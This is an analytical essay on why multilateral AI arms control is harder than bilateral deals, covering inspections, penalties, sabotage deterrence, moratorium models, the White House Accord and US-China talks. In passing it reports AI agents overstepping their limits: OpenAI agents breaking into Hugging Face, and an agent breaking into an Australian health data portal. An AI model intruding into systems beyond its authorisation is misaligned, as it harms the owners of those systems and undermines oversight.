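Excluding a country encourages it to join an agreement only if joining would end the exclusion. American chip controls on China don't offer that exchange, since they apply whether or not Chinese developers hold back. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again and extended them to data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium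 and antimony to the United States, but only until late November. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, said that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls".

Exclusion can also create new competitors, because a country that can't buy chips has a reason to make them. With only two parties, an excluded rival at worst becomes self-sufficient, but with several, it may also supply the other countries the treaty shuts out, and the members then lose their leverage over all of them. So exclusion probably works best early, while no alternative source of chips exists, and as a threat alongside an open offer of membership.

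### Checking five parties

The number of pairs among *n* parties is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. If each party sends its own inspectors to every other, it takes two teams per pair, and the work soon becomes unmanageable:

| Parties | Pairs | Teams if each party inspects every other | Teams if a common inspectorate sends one to each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
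| 10 | 45 | 90 | 10 |

A common inspectorate, like the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear material, avoids most of the problems of having rivals inspect each other. It can hold everyone to the same standard, and it serves small countries that couldn't afford their own inspectors. A lab also reveals its secrets to one neutral body rather than to each rival.

The parties to an AI arms control agreement have to believe that its inspectorate is neutral. American officials admitted in 1999 that their spies had worked under cover on United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq. An AI inspectorate would be a tempting target for spies, because one informer there could learn every party's secrets. Large countries would no doubt keep using their own intelligence services as well. They might then contradict the inspectors, and some members would have no way to tell who was right.

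It is also unclear how much inspectors could establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels was feasible as of January 2026. The report adds that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems.

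The inspection levels were designed for companies that want customers and insurers to trust them. A treaty's inspectors would have to assume that some member was trying to deceive them, so they would need the highest level of inspection in every member country. If uncontrolled AI from any one country could harm all the others, the agreement is only as reliable as the inspections in the least open country.

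Rendall and colleagues suggest that artificial general intelligence could monitor arms control agreements. But a monitoring system built by one of the five competitors would worry the other four.

Even good evidence of a breach might not identify the culprit. With five parties, an innocent one has four suspects, and the guilty one can accuse others too. A Chinese model might be running in a Malaysian data centre for a company registered in a third country. The simplest remedy is to make each country answerable for every large data centre on its territory, whoever rents it. Inspectors would then have a fixed list of sites to check, and host countries would have a reason to find out what the data centres' customers were doing, though some may lack the expertise to do so.

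### Who bears the cost of punishment

If the members of an arms control agreement respond to a breach by racing again, they punish themselves as well and increase the danger for everyone. Narrower penalties, such as refusing to sell chips to the offender, do less damage, but the countries that make chips would lose a lot of money and the others none. Each member would prefer somebody else to impose the penalty, and a member that quietly kept trading could profit from it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments restricted Russia's access to chips, but traders continued to supply them through third countries.

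Punishment can also break up the group. In the five-party example, each party gets a payoff of 1 when all show restraint. Expelling an offender leaves four members with 0.6 each. If the offender's closest ally leaves in protest, the remaining three get 0.2 each, and if one more leaves, the last two would do better by racing. The treaty could have survived the original breach, but not the loss of the offender's allies, which can't happen when there are only two parties.

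Members of an arms control agreement may excuse a breach by a popular or powerful country, and others will notice. Referring the case to the United Nations Security Council wouldn't help against the largest competitors, since the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions.

Paying in instalments avoids some of these difficulties, because the other members save money when they stop paying a member that cheats. Agreeing on a proportionate penalty in advance also helps, and the naval powers tried to do this in 1930. But a rich country may treat a mild penalty as the price of cheating.

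### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a form of deterrence that requires no treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage its project, at first with covert cyberattacks and as a last resort by attacking its data centres. If every state expects this, none should try. Rivals need to spy on each other well enough to see a dangerous project coming, but they don't need to trust each other. Large data centres are hard to hide or protect, which makes such projects easier to detect and sabotage.

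A threat to sabotage an AI project is less dependable when several states could carry it out. The state that attacks risks retaliation, while every rival benefits. Suppose stopping the project is worth 2 to each rival and the saboteur loses 1. A single rival would certainly act. With two rivals, each would prefer that the other act, and if they can't coordinate, the stable outcome is for each to act with a probability of 50 per cent. The project then goes ahead a quarter of the time. With four rivals, each acts with a probability of only 21 per cent, and the project goes ahead 40 per cent of the time.

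This argument assumes that the rivals are equally frightened and equally able to act. If one of them has much more to fear, it will probably attack and the others will leave it to do so, as allies in the 1930s sometimes left each other to confront a threat. The state planning the project would then need to deter or buy off only that rival.

More rivals also create more chances of a mistaken attack. If each rival has a 5 per cent chance in a given year of misreading an ordinary project as a bid for dominance, the chance that at least one of four rivals does so is 19 per cent. The victim may not know whom to blame, and a state could gain by attacking one rival in a way that implicated another. Rendall and colleagues warn that advanced AI would make deception easier for third parties, and that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

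Accidents could also look like sabotage. OpenAI took a week to conclude that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory that was training a new model, the Chinese government might not have waited a week or believed the explanation.

Finally, when several competitors are close to the front, stopping the leading project just puts the second one in the lead. A saboteur would have to attack that project too, or convincingly threaten all of them at once, which is a much larger task than watching a single rival. Sabotage might still deter one state that was far ahead of everyone else, but with five competitors at similar levels, it seems as likely to start a conflict as to prevent one.

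### A moratorium out of self-interest

Fear alone might also lead governments to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates how afraid two states would have to be. Each state either pauses, which the model treats as perfectly safe, or races, which carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if that state wins. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe costs both states *C*.

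A state will pause, as long as the other does, if

*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *P* − 1

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and *s* is the 0.85 chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. *B* measures how much speed a state gains by racing, and *P* is the chance that the other state wins if both pause. In the model's main example, *W* is 1 and *B* is 1.5.

If the states are level, *P* is 0.5, and each will pause if the other does when *C* is at least 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

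A large lead makes the leader more cautious and the laggard less so. If the leader has an 82 per cent chance of winning when both pause, it will pause once *C* reaches 2.6, even if the laggard races, but the laggard will keep racing until *C* reaches 3.2.

The model has only two states because so few have the necessary computing power and talent. Extending the formula to *n* equal states, by replacing *P* with 1 − 1/*n*, supports the paper's prediction that more states would make a moratorium harder:

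| States | *C* needed to pause if all the others do | *C* needed to pause even if all the others race |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 14.8 |

A state that races alone improves its chance of winning by 32 to 36 percentage points in all three cases. But the danger added by racing matters only if that state wins, which happens 82 per cent of the time against one rival and 53 per cent against four. The added danger therefore does the state less harm on average when it has more rivals.

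Even the threshold for five states isn't very high. A government that thought a catastrophe might kill everyone would surely rate it more than three times as bad as victory was good. Its obstacle would be doubt about what the others would do.

The model probably makes pausing look too attractive, because in it, when every state pauses, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and collects the prize. A real moratorium would delay the prize, perhaps for decades. The model also leaves out a middle course, in which states continue to develop AI but spend more on safety.

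*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also presents evidence that fear of losing control is growing, including a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. Much of the evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and signing a declaration requires almost nothing of a government. The evidence is a poor guide to what leaders in Beijing believe, and a worse one to what leaders in a third or fourth country believe. In a group of five equal states, the least worried one decides whether the moratorium holds.

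### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as a commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI, so he doesn't expect it to slow the race.

The accord avoids the difficult choices involved in an agreement among several competitors. It requires so little restraint that a company risks little by signing before its rivals, so it doesn't need a minimum number of signatories to take effect. It also doesn't pay anyone to join. Every signatory is American, and the accord doesn't restrict Chinese developers or American companies that didn't sign.

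Nvidia's signature is the most interesting because other signatories depend on its chips. Nvidia could refuse to sell to a company that failed an audit, which would be an effective way to exclude that company inside one country. The accord doesn't require this, and Nvidia would lose sales by doing it. Google would suffer less from a refusal than the others because it designs its own chips.

The case for the accord is that it was quick to agree on and gives auditors practice examining a leading developer from the inside. Governments would need people with that experience if they later wanted an international inspectorate.

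### The US–China dialogue

Four days earlier, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the talks were to take place by November. The two governments didn't share a name for the subject. The Americans called it "super intelligence", and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected this wording, without adopting it.

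The planned US-China AI incident channel would reduce the risk that one government mistook the other's accident for an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones justified an alert. Neither government had explained by mid-November who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

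A channel between two countries also leaves out other victims. VOA notes that Australia has said an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government's health data portals, but Australia is not part of the arrangement. Connecting every pair among five countries would take ten separate channels. A shared centre would need only five connections, but each country would have to accept that a warning about its own failures would reach all the others. Triolo thinks that even the two-country channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

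Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua, was vaguer. It reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither account defines a major operation or explains how anyone would check compliance.

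The United States and China give up little by making this limited pledge, because neither wants a machine to start a war by mistake. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder for them to agree on anything that would hold either country back.

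Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen that same day. The three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in a joint declaration, but only Trump and Xi reached the understanding about human control. Such an understanding may matter most for Russia. Rendall and colleagues think automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they note that the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was a step towards automating a nuclear launch. If Russia or another nuclear power went further, the United States and China could both keep to their understanding and still face a war started by a machine.
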